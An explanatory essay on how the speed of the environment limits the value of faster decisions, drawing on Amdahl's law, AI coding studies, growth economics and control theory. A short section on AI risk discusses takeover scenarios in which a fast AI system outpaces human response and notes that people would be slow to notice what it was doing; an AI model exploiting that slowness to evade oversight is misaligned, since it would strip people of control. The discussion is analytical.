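# Environmental clock speed as a limit on the value of fast decisions

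## What environmental clock speed means

Environmental clock speed is how quickly an environment carries out an agent's action and returns a result the agent can learn from. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as a person, a company, a control circuit or an AI system. The controller of a car's airbag works in a very fast environment. It has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire the bag, according to *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a review of what faster computing is worth. A correct decision made much later is no use to the people in the car. A drug trial is a very slow environment. Patients take the drug, their disease runs its course, and the result arrives after years. That wait is the same whether the analyst then needs a month or a second to read the result.

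Such contrasts suggest a general claim that an agent benefits from deciding faster only to the extent that its environment lets it act and learn faster. The claim is close to a truism in this form, but there is disagreement about how much a slow environment reduces the benefit of deciding faster in a given case.

### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is one round of observing, deciding, acting and waiting for the outcome. Decision latency is the time from an observation to the choice of an action. A faster mind directly shortens this latency, but the rest of the cycle depends largely on the environment.

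Even observing the environment takes time. Light and sound reach a sensor at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast it samples. If the intensity is I and the sensor takes f samples a second, each sample holds only I/f units of energy, as Sandberg points out, so a sensor that samples fast enough collects mostly noise. Acting also takes a minimum amount of time. A signal that travels at speed v needs 2L/v seconds to cross a machine of length L and come back, and in that time a processor of frequency f runs through 2Lf/v cycles. Doubling the processor's frequency doubles the number of cycles it spends waiting but doesn't shorten the wait. The machine also has to move, and many devices take longer to move the larger they are.

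The environment keeps changing while an agent thinks. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), a paper on language models that control agents in simulated rescues, describes how the agent observes, thinks for some seconds, and then acts on information that is now that many seconds old. Many simulators hide this problem by freezing while the model computes. It has to be measured in wall-clock time, the time that passes in the outside world, rather than in steps of computation. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) also notes that hazards and opportunities can appear, and other agents can move, while an agent is still reasoning.

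Latency therefore lengthens the cycle and makes the agent act on older information. Both effects matter a great deal in a crash. They matter little in a drug trial, because an extra week of thought adds little to a five-year wait and the patients' condition at the end of the trial is already on record.

### Why more copies do not shorten the wait

Throughput is how much work gets finished per unit of time, however long each piece takes. It is easy to confuse with speed, particularly for AI, because a company that has trained one model can run many copies of it. A thousand copies can read a thousand trial reports in the time one copy needs to read one, but the extra copies don't make patients recover any sooner.

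*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double it in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and a real gain probably takes several passes. Each pass is a feedback round, a batch of trials whose results the engineers know before they choose the next batch. The rounds form a critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which sets the shortest possible total time. Extra engineers can try more things within a round, but they cannot eliminate the sequence without better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line.

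Some purely mental work must also be done in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that parallel hardware cannot efficiently solve certain problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making, because each step depends on the result of an earlier one.

Copies can still help. A laboratory that tests twenty drug candidates side by side may need fewer rounds than one that tests them singly. But gains from parallel work should be assessed separately from gains from speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, compares one person who works at ten times normal speed with ten people who work in parallel. The fast person finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner than one ordinary person would, while the ten people find it only a bit sooner.

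Large headline numbers can obscure this distinction. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human. This would increase total mental labour 900-fold, but only the faster thinking would shorten a single chain of thought. Neither change would make an experiment run faster on the same computers. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments was a likely bottleneck.

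### How fast an AI system thinks

The January 2024 blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock speed is a misleading measure of AI speed. The most familiar argument for enormous machine speed compares synapses in the brain, which typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, with the clock in a modern AI chip, which ticks about a billion times a second. But a chip can't do a useful piece of thinking in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications each, and every layer needs the output of the one before. Each token (a word or piece of a word) then takes 200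 multiplications in a row, which last 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million ticks. At that rate, the model produces about 50 tokens a second.

The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds. With 100 requests in one batch, it would produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, while each user would still receive 50. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats this as an economic choice between selling faster answers to each customer and selling cheaper tokens to all of them. It cites top speeds of roughly 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, a small model, and 150 for the larger Llama 3 70B. All these figures depend on the hardware and models of their day, but the reasoning from ticks to tokens has aged better.

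Even tokens per second can mislead, because an agent that reasons at length generates many tokens before each move. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models and human volunteers on tasks that keep moving while the player thinks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The models can write a page far faster than any person, but they were slower than people at steering a snake around a screen. An agent's speed depends on the task, so the useful measure is its decision latency on the task in question.

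### Speed that pays in steps

Sandberg uses the example of a car to show how the value of speed depends on the task. Each of three decisions has its own timescale, and computers became fast enough for each one at a different date.

| Decision | Time available | When computing was fast enough | What further speed has brought or may bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire the airbag | 15–30 milliseconds | early 1970s, with dedicated electronics | more sophisticated decisions |
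| Drive the car | seconds to tens of seconds | about 2006 | better driving |
| Plan the trip | minutes | 1990s | convenience |

The dates do not follow the order of the timescales. The airbag has by far the least time but came first, presumably because its decision is so simple. A new kind of automation becomes possible more or less as soon as the whole computation fits into the time that the environment allows. Speed-ups that fall short of that point may bring no benefit, and those beyond it bring refinement. Weather forecasting went through the same change. A forecast that takes years to compute is worthless, but the same forecast is useful if it takes hours.

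A tenfold speedup therefore has no fixed value. It might take a system past a threshold, or it might come beyond the threshold, where extra speed adds little. Jang (2025), in *Ultra Instinct*, expects one such threshold in conversation. Chatbots in 2025 took about half a second to begin an answer, whereas people in natural conversation switch five to ten times a second. Jang predicts that an assistant that reacted in 100 milliseconds would feel like a different kind of thing. Jang's company builds humanoid robots and would profit if the prediction were right, but the prediction is easy to check.

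Software testing shows how extra speed can stop helping. The testing time needed to find bugs is proportional to the average time between failures. Failures inside a fast program turn up quickly, but when failures arise only as the program interacts with users or the outside world, the people or the environment become what Sandberg calls "the slow critical path", however fast the code runs.

### Who has made the argument

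Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known description of a fast mind in a slow world, a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces. To a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed, a friend's falling teacup takes hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers. Bostrom uses the example to show how much time such a mind has, but the same arithmetic means that if the new cup takes a day to arrive, the mind waits for what feels like 27 years.

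Others have emphasised that wait, including the writer Kevin Kelly in an essay against what he called "thinkism". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the external world limits how fast AI itself can develop. He defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who worries about rapid and poorly signalled AI progress. Narayanan says an AI system can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations that do real tasks, and the pace of those organisations limits how quickly it gains experience.

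The fullest general statement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots has fallen. Amodei proposes to ask in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He offers what he calls a guess at the factors that become scarce when intelligence is plentiful:

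- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people react at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose among them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors compound, and a vastly better computer sees only slightly further ahead.
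- **Constraints from humans.** Law, habit and the behaviour of governments slow down many things that are technically possible.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

The first and fourth items both make an agent wait, but for different reasons. A physical wait, such as for cell growth or shipping, is set by nature or existing equipment. A rule-made wait is set by law, procedure or custom, and people could shorten it. A clinical trial involves both kinds of wait.

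Amodei uses this list to reject two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time even for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The second is that data and social factors limit the pace so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, though he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising it as a serious concern. He expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them later, for instance by developing a cell-culture test that replaces an animal experiment. The essay provides a way to sort the cases but very few measurements, so it cannot establish how long "at first" lasts.

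### Why it matters for AI risk

Some accounts of an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control that people can no longer take back, depend on the system acting faster than people can respond. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, and called such a country a grave threat to national security. The same essay repeats the earlier caveat that the response time of the physical world or of software may limit such a system.

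Human slowness can both delay a fast AI system and help it. The system would have to work through suppliers, builders and officials, who would slow it down, but people would also be slow to notice what it was doing and react. Which effect is larger depends on how much of a given plan relies on people. Waiting periods imposed by rules are an especially doubtful protection, because they bind those who respect the rules. Cotra makes this point about harmful uses of AI in general, arguing that regulation and public reluctance hold back legitimate products far more than they hold back someone who means harm.

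### The claim in testable form

Narayanan concedes that the speed-limit thesis is too loose to become a yes-or-no forecasting question, but maintains that evidence can count for or against it. The thesis becomes more exact when it is narrowed to decisions. The gain from lower decision latency depends on how much of the cycle the latency takes up, how stable the controlled system is, and what rivals do. If a team decides in one hour and then waits 99 for the result, an instant decision shortens the cycle by only 1%. A helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers and makes the boat sway from side to side, so a small cut in latency can determine whether he controls the boat at all. Sandberg notes that in some financial markets, the fastest trader can take most of the winnings, even if he is only slightly faster than the others.

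Faster decisions should therefore change results very little when the wait is long, the system is stable and there is no competition. An experimenter can test this by varying the speed of either the agent or its environment while holding the other fixed. Large gains from faster decisions under those conditions would count against the claim. So would finding a way to avoid the wait altogether. Narayanan told Cotra that truly convincing simulations, or skills that carry over from games to open-ended work, would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

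## How much a faster decision shortens the whole cycle

The time that one decision cycle takes is the sum of its four stages. With O for observing, D for deciding, A for acting and W for waiting for the outcome, the cycle time is

T = O + D + A + W

Now let deciding become k times faster while the other stages stay as they were. D shrinks to D/k. If p is the share of the original cycle that went on deciding, so that p = D/T, the other three stages together take (1 − p)T and the faster decision takes pT/k. The speed-up is the old cycle time divided by the new one:

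speed-up = T / [(1 − p)T + pT/k] = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

If deciding takes up a fraction p of the cycle and becomes k times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(1 − p + p/k) times faster. As k grows, this speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), a limit that even an agent that decides instantly cannot exceed. A team that spends half of each cycle deciding can at most double its pace, and one that spends a tenth can speed up by at most about 11%.

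### A cell experiment and a network fault

Two invented cases with round numbers show how much the results can differ. In the first, a biologist treats a dish of cells, lets them grow for 160 hours, and then spends 8 hours analysing the result and choosing the next treatment. Each round takes 168 hours, or one week, so the biologist completes 52 rounds a year. If an AI system does this last step 100 times faster, in about five minutes, a round takes about 160.1 hours and the biologist completes nearly 55 a year.

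In the second case, part of a computer network fails. An engineer needs 30 minutes to diagnose the fault and 1 minute to repair it. If an AI system diagnoses the fault 100 times faster, the diagnosis takes 18 seconds and the whole job takes 1.3 minutes instead of 31, which is about 24 times faster.

| Speed of deciding | Cell experiment: hours per round | Speed-up | Network fault: minutes to repair | Speed-up |
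|---|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 168 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 164 | 1.02 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 10 times faster | 160.8 | 1.04 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 100 times faster | 160.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
| 1,000 times faster | 160.0 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 30.1 |
| instant | 160 | 1.05 | 1 | 31 |

The speed-up reaches half its ceiling when deciding takes as long as everything else in the cycle combined, which happens at k = p/(1 − p). For the network fault, that is a factor of 30. Beyond that point, the environment takes up most of the remaining time. In the cell experiment, deciding already took far less time than everything else before any AI system was used. Instant analysis would save the biologist 8 hours, the same as cells that grew 5% faster.

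### Amdahl's law and the critical path

This reasoning comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used it to argue against computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for what he called data management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit such a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest of the work. This range fits the formula. Half of 40% is 20%, and 1/0.2 is 5, while a third of 40% is about 13%, which gives 7.5.

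Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 pointed out. The formula now taught as Amdahl's law, for instance in UMSL's lecture notes *Moore's Law*, uses the number of processors, N, in place of k and has the same ceiling, 1/(1 − P).

The formula holds when the stages run one after another. In most real projects, some stages run in parallel, and saving an hour shortens the cycle only if that hour is on the critical path. Suppose that between rounds a technician needs 6 hours to clean and recalibrate the incubator while the biologist does 8 hours of analysis. The critical path runs through the analysis because it takes longer. Cutting the analysis to five minutes saves 2 hours instead of nearly 8, because the next batch of cells still has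 to wait for a clean incubator. Once the analysis takes less than 6 hours, the critical path runs through the cleaning, and speeding up the analysis further saves no time.

Adding up the hours people spend thinking does not give p, because some of those hours overlap with a wait. A biologist who reads papers while the cells grow does useful work, but reading faster will not start the next round sooner.

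### Where the formula misleads

Cycles can overlap. A laboratory with 20 incubators could start a new batch every 8 hours, and one analyst working around the clock could just keep up with the results. Adding incubators would not raise throughput unless analysis also became faster. If analysis became 100 times faster, the same analyst could keep up with 2,000 incubators, and throughput could rise a hundredfold rather than by the 5% given by the formula. The drawback, as with any parallel trials, is that each batch in the original 20-incubator laboratory starts before the results of the previous 20 are known.

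More thinking can also reduce the number of cycles. Twenty weekly rounds of the cell experiment take 3,360 hours, and instant analysis cuts that to 3,200. If better choices of treatment lead to the answer in ten rounds, the project takes 1,680 hours even if each analysis still takes 8 hours. An agent that thinks 100 times faster may therefore do better to spend the same 8 hours on what would have been 800 hours of analysis. Users of large computers often face the same choice. Justin Rattner of Intel noted in the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential part can become negligible when the problem grows along with the machine.

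More thought only helps if it improves the choice, though, and deciding too hastily can lose time. Twenty-one rounds of 160 hours also take 3,360 hours, so one extra round caused by a hasty decision would cancel all the time the biologist saved by making the analysis instant.

The share p changes as stages become faster. After the hundredfold speed-up, diagnosis takes up 23% of the network repair instead of 97%, and making it ten times faster again saves only 16 seconds. A faster environment raises p. If a new test gave the biologist an answer in 8 hours instead of 160, analysis would fill half the cycle, and the same hundredfold speed-up would almost double the pace. An estimate of p therefore holds only for the equipment and methods in use at the time, and fast analysis that seems nearly worthless now could become valuable once the experiment is faster.

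Deadlines and timetables also affect how much a faster decision is worth. If a backup battery keeps a hospital's phones working for 20 minutes after the network fails, a repair that takes 31 minutes comes too late. Making the diagnosis twice as fast cuts the repair to 16 minutes and prevents the outage. Cutting the repair further, to 1.3 minutes, only adds a margin of safety. Similarly, if the biologist has a weekly slot on a shared microscope, a round that takes 170 hours misses the next slot by 2 hours and has to wait for the one after, so each round takes two weeks. Saving 2 hours then doubles the pace. A colleague whose rounds take 168 hours already makes each weekly slot, so even instant analysis would not speed up the work.

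Finally, the derivation assumes that the wait stays the same when decisions speed up. This is reasonable for cells, whose growth rate doesn't depend on how quickly the analyst works. The assumption can fail when the next stage depends on people with limited hours, because faster work upstream can create a queue and lengthen the wait.

### What happened when AI sped up one stage

Software companies have recently run into this problem because AI has made writing code much faster, while people still review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before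 it becomes part of the product.

The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with that of developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Part of the company-wide rise may have come from AI that reached everyone at once.

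Reviewers had to absorb the extra work. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. This is the only one of the three studies described here that measures waiting directly, because the company's records carry timestamps. After the goal was introduced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 3% less time than others from the first saved change to submission. They then waited about 15% longer for a first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to the end. Overall they took 22% longer. (These are comparisons of average logarithms, so the parts need not add up to the whole.) The comparison adjusts for the author, the month and the size of the change, but AI-written changes may still have been harder to review in ways that the data don't capture. The measurement also starts at the first saved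 change, so it excludes any earlier time savings from AI.

The queue for human review is easier to see in the slowest cases. At the peak in 2025, one merged pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. Among those that received a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, the figure was about 114 hours. For this reviewed group, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with roughly 63 before the surge. The overall delay fell in 2026 mainly because fewer changes waited for such a review. The share of merged pull requests that received one fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

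Rules created this wait, and the company shortened it by changing who had to review what. The study is good evidence that speeding up one stage of work can lengthen the wait at a later stage when review capacity is short. It has little relevance to waits caused by natural processes, and it doesn't measure how much the extra code was worth. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversals are a coarse measure and can miss defects that accumulate slowly.

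Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at many more developers and followed their work further towards the customer. They used data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison developers were privately using AI too. Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the developer types. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at almost every stage towards a finished product:

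| Measure of output | With all three kinds of AI tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The table contains counts but no waiting times, so we can't use it to test whether Amdahl's formula explains the results. The formula would give a speed-up of 1.3 if writing code once took about a quarter of the time between releases and became 17 times faster. But reviewers may have been overloaded, which is close to the explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour. Developers may also have packed more changes into each release or released on a fixed timetable, or perhaps nobody wanted more releases.

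A lack of demand would limit useful output even if review took no time. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

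In science, the slow stage is often physical. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey. The 637 respondents, all scientists in the US or UK, reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation.

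The answers are consistent with a fast stage feeding a slow one, but they are weak evidence about waiting time. They are self-reports, and saving seven hours of labour shortens a project only if those hours lie on its critical path. The size of a backlog must also be divided by the rate of testing to give a waiting time. A laboratory that has 30 ideas and tests ten a year has a three-year queue if it intends to test them all, which it may not. When ideas are easy to generate, the list can grow without delaying any of the good ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the resulting problem as one of selection, in which researchers should weigh how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test, and how much the result would reduce their uncertainty. A growing backlog might only mean that researchers have not yet learned to choose well from a longer list.

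Scientists' use of AI leans towards desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) reports the company's own usage data from 207,000 research sessions, then presents scenarios for how much AI could raise output in each field. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account of the study, current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and the largest gain in any scenario is about 16 times, if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Laboratory work keeps the gains in biology and chemistry lower. These scenarios depend on an economic model, so they don't measure the bottleneck, but they show how strongly the gains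 depend on the work AI doesn't take over.

### The economists' version

Economists have a more general form of Amdahl's argument. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy in which output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, output is

Y = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

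A negative ρ means that plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Now suppose that a share p of the tasks becomes k times more productive, that all tasks started out equal, and that workers and machines stay where they are. Output then rises by a factor of

[(1 − p) + p·k^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, this is exactly Amdahl's formula. Lower values of ρ reduce the gain. If machines became infinitely productive at 90% of tasks, output would rise tenfold at ρ = −1 but only about 2.2-fold at ρ = −3. The lower value is plausible because it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean that one input cannot replace another at all), which is what Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human effort in software. Their model has a different structure, with stages in a chain, so the match is only a rough guide.

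In this picture, "what is essential and yet hard to improve" limits long-run growth. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power generation. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period. Charles Jones makes the same point in a later essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. That fits the weak-link account, though nobody knows how the economy would have grown without better computers.

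The slow tasks may themselves be automated, a case the same chapter also covers. With ρ below zero, growth does not explode as long as a fixed share of the tasks needs people. If machines can do every task, growth rates can rise without limit. If they can do every research task, output could in theory become infinite in a finite time, provided new ideas don't become too much harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth can continue at a steady, higher rate.

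The argument therefore depends on how many tasks can't yet be automated, and whether that will change. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the same chapter to make a sceptical case, since automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. Amdahl was fairly relaxed about the bottlenecks in single-processor computers, because engineers had overcome each of them so far, although he wrote that "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks".

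Even under full automation, intelligence might not speed up physical work. Aghion and colleagues model both possibilities. In one version, progress in cognitive tasks keeps raising productivity in physical ones, so an explosion in the first causes one in the second. In the other, physical productivity has a fixed maximum that even a superintelligent system can't exceed. Which version applies depends on the particular task and on what engineers can do to speed it up, so it can't be determined from economic theory.

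Automating a task also does not necessarily make it quick. The economists' model is mainly about how much the economy can produce, and more machines can often make up for slow ones in that respect. A robot could tend the biologist's incubators day and night, and a company with enough money could build thousands of them, but each batch would still need its 160 hours until somebody found faster-growing cells or a test that didn't need them. Code review was easier to speed up because most of the delay came from waiting for people's attention and from the rules that required it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and overtook human review within months of the new goal.

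## When quick reactions are needed for control, and when waiting is better

In the formula for cycle time, a late decision only adds time. That is accurate for the biologist, whose cells sit in the incubator until the next treatment. Other systems keep moving between decisions, and a late correction can push them further off course. The reaction time a controller needs then depends on how fast the system moves, and engineers can often calculate it.

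### Measure, correct, measure again

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares it with a target, makes a correction and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a driver does it with the car's position in its lane. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists the benefits of feedback, including resistance to disturbances and the ability to build good systems from bad components. It also lists two drawbacks: feedback may cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

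Delay is a common cause of the instability. Suppose water takes 10 seconds to travel from a shower's tap to the shower head. This delay between a command and its first visible effect is called the dead time. The water comes out at 30 °C and the bather wants 38 °C, so she turns the tap up by 8 degrees. Five seconds later the water still feels like 30 °C, and she turns it up by another 8. The tap now delivers water at 46 °C. She briefly feels 38 °C and thinks the temperature is right, but then the hotter water reaches her. If she keeps checking every five seconds and correcting by the full difference between the temperature she feels and 38 °C, the water will swing between 30 °C and 46 °C forever.

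Checking more often makes this worse. If a bather made the same full correction every second, she would have the tap at its hottest setting before any warmer water arrived. She would get her 38 degrees by turning the tap once and then waiting 10 seconds.

She can also turn the tap smoothly, at a rate of k times the gap she feels. If θ is the dead time and e(t) is the gap at time t, then

e′(t) = −k · e(t − θ)

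The gap shrinks to zero only if kθ is less than π/2. With a dead time of 10 seconds, she must correct less than 16% of the gap per second. A widely used tuning rule for industrial controllers is more cautious and makes the response time at least as long as the dead time. For the shower, that means correcting no more than 5% of the gap per second.

The bather's reaction time is part of θ. If she needs 0.2 seconds to feel the water and move her hand, the total delay is 10.2 seconds, and reacting ten times faster raises the limit on k by less than 2%. In a machine whose other delays totaled only 0.02 seconds, the same improvement would raise the limit 5.5-fold.

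A stable process such as the shower stays stable with any dead time if the corrections are gentle enough. But if a system runs away when left alone, no ordinary (linear) controller can steady it once the dead time exceeds a certain limit.

### How often to take a reading

A digital controller reads its sensors at intervals and holds its output constant in between. Holding the output acts like an extra delay of about half an interval, and a disturbance that arrives just after a reading goes uncorrected for a whole one. Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, in *Computer Control*, give a common rule for choosing the interval h:

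ωh = 0.1 to 0.6

Here ω is the natural frequency, in radians per second, that the designer wants the controlled system to have. A full cycle is 2π radians, so the rule amounts to about 10 to 60 readings per cycle. If a ship's heading swings from side to side once a minute, a reading every one to six seconds is enough.

A result by the engineer Hendrik Bode helps explain why more readings soon stop helping. The sensitivity at a given frequency is a disturbance's effect with the controller divided by its effect without it, so a value below 1 means that the controller helps. Bode showed that for a stable system, the logarithm of the sensitivity averages zero over all frequencies, so a controller that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify some faster ones. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who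 moves dirt around but never gets rid of any.

A sampled controller can spread the dirt only over frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Mohtadi, in *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, works out what this costs in a simplified case. Let the controller reduce all disturbances up to a certain frequency to a fraction a of their size, and let it take N readings per cycle of that frequency. If the amplification is the same at all higher frequencies up to half the sampling rate, it comes to

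S = (1/a)^(2/(N − 2))

For a controller that cuts slow disturbances to a tenth, the formula gives these values:

| Readings per cycle | Amplification of faster disturbances |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 1.8 times |
| 18 | 1.33 times |
| 60 | 1.08 times |
| 180 | 1.03 times |

Mohtadi puts the point of diminishing returns at about 18 readings per cycle. Going from 6 readings to 60 turns a poor controller into a good one, but going from 18 to 180 makes a modest difference. The real gain at the high end is probably even smaller because, as Stein points out, physical equipment doesn't follow commands faithfully above a certain frequency. A designer therefore can't spread the added sensitivity to disturbances over as wide a range of frequencies as the formula assumes.

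Good design can also make up for infrequent readings. Wittenmark and colleagues simulate the arm of a disk drive, which has to move to a new track and stop there. Their first controller, which copies a continuous design, works well with about 21 readings per cycle but becomes unstable with about 4.5. They then design a controller for the slower rate, using a model of how the arm moves between readings. It brings the arm to the right place after two readings. They call it a common misconception that real-time computing means high-speed computing. The computer has to keep up with the external system, which may be slow.

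### Balancing a stick

A stick balanced on a fingertip falls over when left alone, so it has a maximum delay. Let φ be its angle from the vertical. For small angles, gravity makes the tilt accelerate at aφ. If the stick is uniform and has length L, then a = 3g/(2L), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The hand responds to the tilt and to the speed of tilting, but it responds to both as they were τ seconds ago:

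φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ)

The numbers p and d are the strengths of the two responses. Expanding the delayed terms for slow movements leads to three conditions for balance:

- The response to tilt must overcome gravity, so p > a.
- The response to speed must damp the swings that the late response to tilt sets off, so d > pτ.
- The response to speed is late as well and mustn't be too strong, so dτ < 1 + pτ²/2.

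All three can hold together only if aτ² is less than 2. The stick must therefore be longer than

L = 3gτ²/4

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) give the same limit in *Virtual stick balancing*. Solving it for the delay shows that a stick of length L can be balanced with a delay of up to √(4L/3g), or 0.37 seconds for a one-metre stick.

| Reaction delay | Shortest stick | Growth of a one-metre stick's tilt during the delay |
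|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 1.18 m | 143% (too late to balance it) |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.29 m | 31% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.07 m | 7% |
| 0.02 seconds | 0.003 m | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that the stick starts to fall from rest. A controller that reacts in 0.02 seconds instead of 0.2 can balance sticks a hundred times shorter, down to about 3 millimetres. It also holds the one-metre stick more steadily, though the slower controller can balance that stick too. Sandberg lists such shifts in feedback among the benefits of faster computing, along with higher productivity and earlier results.

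The factor of 3/4 depends on the model. If all the mass is at the tip, as Stein assumes, the same condition gives a shortest stick of 0.20 metres for a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* models a pendulum on a hand-driven cart, which gives 0.39 metres. In each model, halving the delay makes the shortest stick a quarter as long.

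Kovacs and colleagues tested this relationship with 27 beginners, who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. The computer added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds, and the shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay. This length was greater than the formula predicts, which Kovacs and colleagues attribute to errors in sensing the stick and moving the hand. In one of their calculations, allowing for a 10% error in the response to tilt raises the shortest stick from 0.71 to 1.67 metres, as much as making the delay about one and a half times as long would.

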